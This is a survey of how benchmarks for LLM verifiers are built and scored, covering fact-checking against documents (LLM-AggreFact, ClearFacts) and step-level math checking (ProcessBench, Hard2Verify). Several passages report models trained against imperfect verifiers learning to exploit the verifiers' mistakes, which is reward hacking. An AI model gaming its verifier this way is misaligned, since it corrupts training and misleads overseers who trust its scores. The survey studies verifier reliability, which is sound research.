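# Benchmarks for LLM verifiers: how objective and subjective test sets are built and how far they can be trusted

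## What these benchmarks test and how they are scored

A verifier is a language model that judges another model's output. Its verdict can be a yes or no, a choice between two responses, the number of a faulty step, or a score. A benchmark for verifiers is a set of items, each with a reference label, which is the verdict counted as correct. A verifier does well when its verdicts match those labels.

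Researchers trained models to identify correct answers to school mathematics problems as early as 2021. In 2023, after GPT-4 appeared, they began prompting general-purpose models to grade open-ended answers, a practice most papers call LLM-as-a-judge. These prompted graders favoured answers based on their position, length or authorship, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, attribute the later move to specially trained verifiers to these biases.

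### Why models check other models

The most obvious reason to mark answers automatically is the number of them. For one benchmark, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, gathered more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models, too many to mark by hand. Anyone who compares models on free-form answers has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Training requires even faster verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model under training writes several responses to a prompt, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely. When no program can check the responses, developers use a verifier instead. They also use reward models, which are verifiers that give each response a numerical score and are usually trained on people's preferences.

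Verifiers can also improve the output of a trained model. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks. A perfect verifier could therefore score 98.9% by choosing among these attempts, while their own verifier reached 86.5% on the benchmark.

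Human oversight breaks down when an agent works faster than a person can review or outside the reviewer's expertise, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) lists critique by auxiliary models among the proposed remedies, along with debate between models and splitting hard tasks into easier ones.

All four uses depend on the verifier being right, but it is often wrong. It can accept a bad response (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. One of these studies tested verifiers on 500 competition mathematics problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably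 Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even frontier models gave substantially noisy verdicts when they checked the work of research and coding agents against detailed criteria.

These errors carry over to models trained with the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak verifier, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts, with a strong one, which agreed on 92%. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of the run.

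### Four forms of the task

The verifier must decide whether a document supports a claim. For example, if the document reads "The clinic opened in 1987 and added a second ward in 1994" and a model's summary claims that the clinic opened with two wards, the right verdict is "not supported". The verifier needs no outside knowledge of the clinic, and a true claim that isn't in the document still counts as unsupported.

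One task is to judge whether a response matches the reference answer (a known correct answer). For example, if a question asks how long a film runs and the reference answer is "90 minutes", a response that ends with "an hour and a half" matches, although a program that compares strings would reject it. Sometimes whether an answer is correct depends on the wording of the question. The fractions 6/8 and 3/4 are equal, but "6/8" is a wrong answer to a request to simplify 6/8. Liu and colleagues found that language models tend to miss this kind of case.

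Some benchmarks require a verifier to find only the first error in a solution, and others require a verdict on every step. For example, a solution to a problem about a $40 shirt that is 25% off, bought with a $5 voucher, might have three steps: 25% of 40 is 10; 40 minus 10 is 35; 35 minus 5 is 30. The second step is wrong because 40 minus 10 is 30. A process reward model, which scores each step separately, can do either task once someone sets a threshold for its scores.

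A preference pair consists of two responses to the same request, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, a user might ask for a retirement present for a colleague. One response proposes a single gift and explains the choice, and the other lists twelve. If a rater picks the single gift, that response is the chosen one, and the verifier has to pick it too. A reward model can score each response without seeing the other, and it passes if the chosen response gets the higher score.

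Different uses call for different forms of evaluation. Xu and colleagues match aligning models with comparing responses, and monitoring outputs with checking steps, because a monitor has to find small mistakes. They also train on two other forms, judging correctness without a reference answer and rating a single response from 1 to 5.

### Objective and subjective items

An objective item has a label that a check can settle regardless of anyone's opinion, such as the shirt's price of $25 after the discount and the voucher. A subjective item's label records what a person or group prefers or judges better, as in the retirement present example.

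Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgeProfile* against using disagreement between verifiers to tell subjective comparisons from objective ones. They had 21 verifiers compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two verifiers picked different overall winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They agreed on which was more harmful 91.5% of the time. Factual accuracy is among the most objective attributes, so the low agreement on it suggests mistakes more than differences in taste.

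Papers disagree about whether judging a single step of a mathematical solution is objective or subjective. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists ProcessBench, in which experts marked the first wrong step of each solution, as a benchmark that "requires subjective evaluation of reasoning path and novelty". In the same table, it lists "deterministic correctness" for PRM800K, an older collection of step labels. Liu and colleagues also class step errors as subjective, but for a different reason. They call a judgment objective when there is a reference answer to compare with, and a single step seldom has one. Other papers treat step labels as facts. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) calls the ProcessBench labels "highly reliable", and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*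 (2026) uses the right-or-wrong step labels of Hard2Verify, a set of competition-level proofs, as ground truth.

The survey's reason looks weak, because *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) told its annotators to look for errors of calculation, logic, concept and completeness, not for a lack of novelty. Step correctness does still depend partly on convention. The last step of the shirt solution, "35 minus 5 is 30", is sound arithmetic on a wrong number. *ProcessBench* calls the correctness of such steps "ambiguous or debatable" and asks only for the first error, while *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Once a benchmark has fixed a rule like that, a competent mathematician can apply it without relying on taste, so step correctness belongs with the objective items. Completeness is less clear-cut, since experts can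 differ over how much justification a step needs.

### Where reference labels come from

An objective item can still carry a wrong label, and how likely that is depends on where the label came from.

| Source of the label | How the label arises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Program check | A program tests the response, for example by running code against unit tests | Thin tests pass wrong programs |
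| Answer key | A person, program or model compares the final answer with a stored reference answer | The key can be wrong, and faulty reasoning can end in a right answer |
| Expert consensus | Several specialists mark the item, and the label stands if enough of them agree | High cost; items on which the experts split may drop out |
| Votes | Users or paid raters pick the response they prefer | The label depends on who voted, and one label hides a split vote |
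| Planted error | A person, program or model puts a known mistake into a correct response | Planted mistakes may differ from the ones models make unprompted |
| Another model | A strong model gives the verdict | The label inherits that model's errors |

Even program checks can accept wrong solutions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public code benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one. Grading against an answer key can go wrong in the comparison as well as in the key itself. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used rule-based programs reject about 14% of correct mathematical answers, mostly because of their format.

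Benchmark builders have the most control when they plant the errors themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o expand a correct answer into a short explanation and then write a flawed version with one of four faults: a false fact, a reversed inference, an overclaim or a missing qualification. They know which response is better because they had the fault added. Pandit and colleagues object to injected errors in general because they may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. Labels from other models draw the sharpest criticism, and *LSR-Ben* (2026) describes such step labels as inaccurate and systematically biased.

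### How verdicts become scores

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, and it means little without its chance level. A guesser scores 50% on preference pairs. Verifiers often favour whichever response comes first, so some benchmarks show each pair in both orders and count the item only if both verdicts are right, which lowers the guesser's score to 25%, as Xu and colleagues note. One way to compare results across such rules is to rescale them:

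(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for chance, a score of 70% on single-order pairs becomes 0.40 and a score of 60% under the both-orders rule becomes 0.47, so the 60% score is the better result. An average can also hide a weakness. On a hard subset of Li and colleagues' items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy of seven models, 89.7%, but caught only 59.2% of the missing qualifications.

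For yes-or-no verdicts, accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. If a test set has 80 correct responses and 20 incorrect ones, a verifier that accepts 76 of the correct ones and rejects 9 of the incorrect ones is 85% accurate, but a verifier that accepts everything is 80% accurate. The other measures are meant to reveal this problem. They use the number of correct responses accepted (TP, here 76), correct responses rejected (FN, 4), incorrect responses rejected (TN, 9) and incorrect responses accepted (FP, 11).

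Macro F1 computes an F1 score for each class and averages the two:

macro F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

Here that is ½ × (0.91 + 0.55) = 0.73.

Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 both start from the verifier's accuracy on correct items, TPR = 76/80 = 0.95, and its accuracy on incorrect items, TNR = 9/20 = 0.45. They differ in how they average them:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 = 0.70

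balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) = 0.61

The second formula, balanced F1, is a harmonic mean, so it is low when either rate is low. A verifier that accepts everything gets 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on balanced F1. On the step labels of Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 56.17 and a balanced F1 of 24.66 for GPT-4.1, both out of 100. Solving the two formulas for the underlying rates gives about 98% and 14%. Weak verifiers on this benchmark mark nearly every step correct, so the 14% must be the share of wrong steps that GPT-4.1 caught. Papers on step checking often call this measure "F1", but it differs from the ordinary F1 score, which ignores true negatives.

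Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example, the observed agreement is 0.85. Of the responses, 80% are labeled correct and the verifier accepts 87%, so the expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13 = 0.72, and κ is 0.46.

Now keep the verifier's two rates fixed and change only the mix of items:

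| Measure | 50 correct, 50 incorrect | 80 correct, 20 incorrect | 99 correct, 1 incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy because of this stability. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses break a safety policy. Verifier A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless responses, while verifier B catches 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on accuracy and macro F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They prefer A because it preserves more of the difference in violation rates when someone uses the verifier to compare two models. The measured gap equals the true gap times (TPR + TNR − 1), known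 as Youden's J, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.1 points with A and 4.9 with B. Gupta and Joshi find that the same factor scales the training signal in reinforcement learning, as long as the verifier's errors are random. Errors that the model can learn to provoke do far more damage than J predicts.

Collot and colleagues also object to using kappa to grade verifiers, because correcting for chance agreement has no purpose once the truth is known. That seems right for objective items. Kappa is useful for checking one source of labels against another, as when Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones on 1,000 examples and got a kappa of 0.93.

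Preference data needs one more tool, because a pile of pairwise choices is not yet a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a score s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If A beats B in 75 votes out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, about 1.1. If B beats C by the same margin, A's score is 2.2 above C's, and the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if nobody compared them. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, ranks models this way, and many reward models learn their scores from preference pairs through the same formula. Kwok and colleagues instead start with a verifier's scores and use the formula to compute the probability that one attempt is better than another. The model assumes that one number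 per competitor is enough. When half the voters want brevity and half want detail, the fitted scores average the two preferences and may not match any actual voter's.

Every measure so far compares a verifier's verdicts with labels. A verifier can also be judged by its downstream performance, meaning how good the results are when it is used to train a model or select a model's outputs. Zheng and colleagues distrust this approach for step checkers, because the outcome of best-of-N sampling depends heavily on which model wrote the candidates. But label-based scores can mislead too. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that a rule-based program had missed, up from 49%, and its precision also rose. Yet the model they trained with the fine-tuned verifier averaged 55.6 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for the one trained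 with the original verifier, because it had learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier's mistakes.

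## Fact-checking against a document: LLM-AggreFact and ClearFacts

Developers use document fact-checking on summaries and on answers that a model wrote from retrieved web pages. The verifier judges whether the document supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

A statement can therefore be true but unsupported, or false but supported. If a document misprints the year a clinic opened, a summary that repeats the misprint is supported. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) calls agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with the world "factuality", which are the usual names. Usage varies, though, and *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, from the main benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, calls support by a document "grounded factuality".

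A sentence can be unsupported because of one small part. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about airlines that blame their delays on weather and labor problems. A guest replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". According to a model's summary, some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The guest disagrees only about labor, so the whole sentence is unsupported.

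### Eleven datasets, two labels

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, which pooled ten existing datasets with human labels. The maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. The benchmark excludes datasets with deliberately inserted errors because it is meant to cover errors that models make on their own. It also excludes FActScore, a set of model-written biographies, because its annotators may have consulted different articles from the ones a system retrieves. A FActScore label can therefore be factually correct but wrong for the document the claim is checked against.

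The ten original datasets differ in what they check and in the labels their annotators could choose:

| Dataset | Statements | Original labels | Unsupported, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | Two labels | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | Two labels | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Sentences from interview summaries | Two labels | 24% |
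| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Sentences from summaries of council meetings | Two labels | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines, with citations | Two labels | 27% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims, with cited pages | Supported, partially supported, not supported | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | Fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts taken from model answers | Complete support, partial support, refuted, irrelevant | 76% |
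| ExpertQA | Sentences answering experts' questions | Complete, partial, incomplete | 20% |
| LFQA | Sentences from long answers | Supported, partially supported, not supported | 41% |

To get two labels, the builders kept the top category as "supported" and merged everything else into "unsupported". For example, if a document says only that a clinic added a second ward in 1994, the claim that it added "a second ward for children" that year is partly supported. The pooled benchmark labels this claim "unsupported", the same as a claim that the document contradicts.

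Merging the categories doesn't make the labels consistent, because each group of annotators had its own sense of how much a reader may infer, and the groups labeled units of different sizes. *Factcheck-Bench* (2024), the published version of the FactCheck-GPT data, has separate labels for claims, sentences and whole documents, and LLM-AggreFact uses the individual claims. In AggreFact-CNN, one label covers a whole summary, which averages 58 words, and a single wrong detail makes the summary "unsupported".

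Some newer benchmarks keep more categories. *DeepFact* (2026) labels sentences in research reports "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory", and a sentence with an inconclusive or contradictory part takes that part's label. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) sets aside opinions as "Unevaluable" and garbled claims as "Unclear". Its labels cost about $7.50 per claim, which helps explain why most researchers reuse existing labels.

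LLM-AggreFact's headline score is the unweighted mean of balanced accuracy across its eleven datasets, so RAGTruth, with 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims, counts as much as WiCE, with 358. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so a verifier that catches one more of them raises its headline score by 0.08 points.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

MiniCheck is also the name of a family of small verifiers built for this task. Human-labeled errors are scarce, so the researchers made synthetic ones. GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that prove it only in combination. GPT-4 then turned all the sentences into a document that supports the claim. Next, it rewrote the document without one of the sentences, and the researchers kept the result as an unsupported example if the remaining sentences no longer proved the fact. A second method deleted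 sentences from real news articles. The best of the original models has 770 million parameters and averaged 74.7 on the ten datasets, against 75.3 for GPT-4. Running it on the test set cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

Scores have risen slowly since then. Across all eleven datasets, *HalluGuard* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 75.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.2. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model, led in mid-November 2026 with 79.5, while a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 77.8. Hobbs and Hinson's own commercial system, which combines three models, also scored 79.5. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored 80.0 and one of its three models, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6 alone, a difference within the noise.

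The order of the five best published systems means little because their scores are within one point of each other, while the 95% interval around GauntletScore's average is two points wide. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training. Systems with similar averages can also make different kinds of errors. On the sample, the frontier model accepted 79.7% of the supported claims and caught 79.5% of the unsupported ones. A cheaper model in the same system accepted 89.5% and caught 67.8%, but its balanced accuracy was just one point lower.

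Scores on ExpertQA have barely improved. GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the six leading published systems of November 2026 score between 59.0 and 60.6, where guessing gives 50. Over the same period, the best score on WiCE rose from 80.4 to 87.1. Low scores can result from the verifiers' limitations. On AggreFact-CNN, the six leaders score 64 to 68, but GauntletScore reached 76.5, partly by checking long summaries one sentence at a time. No such method has helped on ExpertQA, so problems with its labels are a plausible explanation for the low scores.

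### How ClearFacts narrowed the search for bad labels

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) checks 14 datasets for bad labels. Eleven come from LLM-AggreFact, and the other three are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about complex material such as financial tables).

The researchers began by removing unverifiable statements. Llama 3.1 405B read each statement without its document and rejected about 42% of them, including "He supported moving cameras from current locations", which doesn't identify "he". A check for shared word sequences removed another 3% that nearly copied the document. After balancing the two labels and deleting duplicates, they had 1,749 items.

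This filter left statements that are more self-contained than ordinary model output. The model did not have the document, so it also rejected sentences that the document would have made clear. In a test on 100 statements from each source, it kept 94 from REVEAL and only 15 from RAGTruth.

At about four minutes per item, one person would have needed some 117 hours to read everything. The researchers used models to choose what to read:

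1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict on every item and explained it. On 40% of the items, at least one of them contradicted the reference label. The other items kept their labels.
2. GPT-4o mini graded the explanations under three separate prompts, which the paper calls judges. One asked whether the explanation covered every part of the statement, one whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and one whether each inference was sound. Only explanations that passed all three went forward, which left 344 items.
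3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these items together with the model's explanation. They answered two questions: is the reasoning correct, and is anything about it debatable?

If both readers found the model's reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable, the reference label was wrong, since the reasoning led to the opposite verdict. If both found the reasoning incorrect and saw nothing debatable, the model had made a mistake. All other items counted as ambiguous.

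In the first round, the two readers agreed on 52.4% of the items. These items were the most contested fifth of the collection, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. To separate mistakes from real ambiguity, the researchers reviewed 106 items on which the readers disagreed about the reasoning although neither saw anything debatable, and 65 on which the readers disagreed only about whether something was debatable.

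The final count was 117 mislabeled items, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 mistakes by the models. So when a strong model contradicted the label and its explanation passed all three checks, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five. The researchers corrected the 117 labels, moved the 159 ambiguous items into a separate set called GrayFacts, and kept the other 1,590 items as ClearFacts.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

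Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

- Contextual, 38%. An article describes the career of a fashion photographer and gives only the surname Richardson. The statement names Terry Richardson.
- Linguistic, 30%. After an offensive tweet, a betting company's spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The statement says that the company apologized.
- Knowledge, 20%. A table of consonants in the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ. The statement says that the language has the Spanish ñ, which is the same sound, but a reader has to know that.
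- Numerical, 10%. A document gives the average weight of an American man as 197.9 pounds. The statement says "around 198".

The remaining few fit none of these. In all four examples, a model answered "supported" and the original label was different. The last one looks like a plain labeling error, because "around" easily covers a tenth of a pound. The apology is a more convincing example, because careful readers could still disagree about it after a long discussion.

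The MiniCheck researchers found the same problem in their training data. Three of them labeled 40 examples built from claims, with moderate agreement (kappa = 0.51). In one case, the claim is that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the passage says only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

### What cleaning changed

The table gives macro F1 out of 100 for verifiers prompted without worked examples, with ranks among nine verifiers in brackets. It omits the four models that helped find the bad labels.

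| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, which Seo and colleagues present as evidence that bad labels distort rankings. Their detailed results show that cleaning the labels explains only part of the fall. On the eleven LLM-AggreFact sources alone, MiniCheck led o1 by 81.6 to 77.3 before cleaning and still led by 86.7 to 85.4 afterwards. The rest of the fall came from the harder sources that were added, such as CoverBench, where MiniCheck scored 60.0 and o1 scored 81.9.

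The effect on ExpertQA is more striking. Verifiers that would score about 60 on the full dataset score much higher on the part that was kept, with MiniCheck at 78.8 and o1 at 83.8. The measures differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of about 20 points. In the researchers' test, the filter rejected 63 of 100 ExpertQA statements. Of the 100 that entered the collection, 14 were found to be ambiguous, and the number labeled unsupported fell from 50 to 29. Much of the ceiling on ExpertQA therefore seems to come from statements and labels that can't be settled from the documents, although the filter may also have removed some statements that were hard but had a clear answer.

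In the GrayFacts column, every verifier scores lower than a coin flip, which would get at least 33, and Llama 3.1 8B beats o1. The scores are low because an item could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had contradicted its original label, and Seo and colleagues scored the set against those same labels.

The verifiers' ranking mostly reflects how strictly they judge support. o1 labeled about 86% of the GrayFacts items as supported, while the two highest scorers, MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled 56% as supported. A stricter prompt lowered o1's share to about 60%. The first prompt accepted a statement that the document "strongly implied". The stricter one told the model to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document, and added nine worked examples.

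This is why a score on ambiguous items measures familiarity with a dataset's conventions. The article on Richardson gives no basis for deciding whether a surname is enough to support a full name. The annotators decided, through their guidelines or by habit, and another dataset's annotators might have decided the other way. A verifier can match them only if it has learned their rule or happens to use the same one. Capable verifiers also disagree with each other more on such items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

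### Errors that the review could not find

Nobody reviewed the 60% of items on which all four models agreed with the label, or the roughly 350 contested items whose explanations failed a check, so any mistake shared by a label and the models is still in ClearFacts. In one reviewed item, GPT-4o accepted a claim about a man's "youngest son" although the document never said which son he was, and a hurried annotator could make the same mistake.

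The counts of 117 and 159 are therefore lower bounds for these 1,749 items, if the readers' decisions were right. Seo and colleagues say they found few problems among the unread items in preliminary experiments, but they give no figure. They also warn against applying their 16% to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the collection first.

The corrections also tend to favor models' verdicts. Every corrected label matches a verdict from at least one of the four models. The readers saw that model's argument but no opposing argument, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. The four models had also been given the more lenient prompt, which fits the direction of the changes. By the paper's totals, the unsupported class shrank from 869 items to 693, while the supported class grew from 872 to 897. Leaving the four models out of the ranking removes their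 direct advantage, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may share their biases. A random sample of the unread items, labeled by people who saw no model's reasoning, would have measured both problems.

Researchers now use ClearFacts as a standalone test set. *SEVA* (2026) runs its fact-checking agent on all 1,590 items. *TriQua* (2026) reports 87.6 for Qwen3.5-122B and 86.2 for the larger Qwen3.5-397B, both with worked examples in the prompt. The best result in the original study was 88.7, for o1, also with worked examples. *TriQua* also tested three methods that split a statement into smaller claims before checking it, and with the larger model all three scored lower than a direct verdict. *MiniCheck* had similarly found that splitting raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points. The gain that Hobbs and Hinson report on AggreFact-CNN came from summaries of several sentences,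 which contain more claims to separate.

### Labels for freshly generated answers

A fixed collection of model outputs becomes outdated as models change, and its labels can leak into training data. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniFact, a framework that has the model under study answer questions from five public question-answering datasets during the evaluation, instead of using stored outputs. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B, then labels each answer as correct or incorrect. It is given the reference answer and the evidence for it, so it mostly has to compare texts.

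Four undergraduates checked 1,602 of these labels. They agreed with 97.42% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.02% of the others, which leaves about 30 disputed cases. These rates aren't comparable with the 52.4% for ClearFacts, because the ClearFacts readers saw only contested items, many with long documents, while the students checked existing labels on answers to factual questions. Su and colleagues had also removed noncommittal answers.

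UniFact's labels record whether an answer is true, but the verifiers have to find their own evidence in Wikipedia, so they can reject a true answer if their search misses the evidence for it. For example, a model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen plays Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film about the Grinch. One verifier searched with only the question, found no passage about her, and called the answer a hallucination. When the search also included the answer, it found the right passage and the verdict changed.

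Su and colleagues compared such verifiers with methods that look for signs of uncertainty in the answering model, such as low probabilities for the words it chose. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. The uncertainty methods had the best result on four of the six question sets when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and on three when Qwen2.5-14B did. The two approaches tend to fail on different answers, so combining them often helps. On Qwen's answers to TriviaQA questions, a verifier with search scored 0.81, an uncertainty measure 0.70, and the two together 0.86.

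## Finding the wrong step in a solution: ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

A verifier that checks a mathematical solution gets only the problem and the steps, and must work out whether each step follows from the ones before. This differs from checking a claim against a document, where the verifier is given the evidence.

The best-known early collection of step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2023 to train process reward models. It contains about 800,000 human labels for steps in one model's solutions to problems from MATH, a set of high school competition problems. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labelers stopped at the first error. The later steps have no labels, even where one of them repairs the mistake.

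PRM800K makes a poor test set for a related reason. Many of its test solutions end at the first wrong step, so a verifier could find the error by pointing to the last step. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions that could serve as test cases.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, released ProcessBench in December 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from GSM8K (grade school word problems, 400 solutions), MATH (1,000), and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). The verifier must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The score is balanced F1, and a verifier gets credit on a faulty solution only if it names the exact step.

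Models differ a lot in how they break up their text, and a step number means little if one "step" is a single equation and another is half the solution. The researchers therefore removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B insert new ones at logical boundaries. The model also altered the text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

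The annotators had doctoral-level expertise and had passed an entrance exam, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions, which the tested verifiers don't get. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three had given the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% in all, including a few with wrong final answers in which the experts had found no error.

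| Source | Faulty solutions: first three experts agreed | Faulty solutions: five experts needed | Correct solutions: first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% |

The experts agree less often as the problems get harder. They also agree less often on faulty solutions than on correct ones, partly because they have to pick the same step in a faulty solution, while there is only one way to answer "no error".

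The table covers only the solutions that were kept. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of those, or about 46% of all the solutions they read. More than a quarter of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions have a label that two of the five experts did not give.

Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the benchmark easier. Some of the discarded solutions probably contained a subtle mistake that only one or two of the five experts noticed, and finding such mistakes does not raise a verifier's score. ProcessBench scores therefore probably overstate how well a verifier would do on a random sample of the same models' solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards may bias the benchmark, but add that these problems may have been too hard for their annotators. Seo and colleagues removed the ambiguous items from ClearFacts but did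 not discard them.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

ProcessBench includes equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, to measure how often a right answer came from faulty reasoning. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

For example, suppose the problem is to find the smallest value of x + 4/x for positive x. A solver might claim that a sum is always smallest when its terms are equal, set x = 2 and get 4. The answer is right, but the claim is false in general, and the solver never shows why it works here.

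The exact shares depend on the models, which were mostly weaker than current ones, and on the rule that a missing justification counts as an error if it affects the solution's validity. Discarding solutions that experts couldn't agree on probably lowered the shares, because experts found it harder to agree on faulty solutions.

This is a problem for any training method that looks only at final answers, since it rewards the faulty solutions too. It also undermines an automatic way of labeling steps. To label the training data for Math-Shepherd, a process reward model from 2023, a model continued each partial solution several times, and the label depended on how often it reached the right answer. If models often reach right answers from wrong steps, many of those labels are wrong. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd scored 23.8, while a model that Zheng and colleagues trained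 on PRM800K's human labels scored 44.3. The two also have different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Newer models seem to do the same, although the evidence is weaker because it comes from other models' verdicts, which nobody checked by hand. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) had a panel of models look for defects in 1,920 solutions that Nemotron 3 Super wrote to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American competition. The panel found at least a minor defect in 877 solutions. Of these, 372 had wrong answers, and the other 505 were 33% of the 1,536 solutions with right answers.

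*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that rewrites a model's answer as a chain of formal-looking steps and certifies it only if verifiers approve. The paper reports that 87.6% of the certified answers matched the answer key, but that outside models accepted only 61–68% of the certified reasoning. Pairs of these outside models agreed barely more than they would by chance, so the 61–68% figure is rough.

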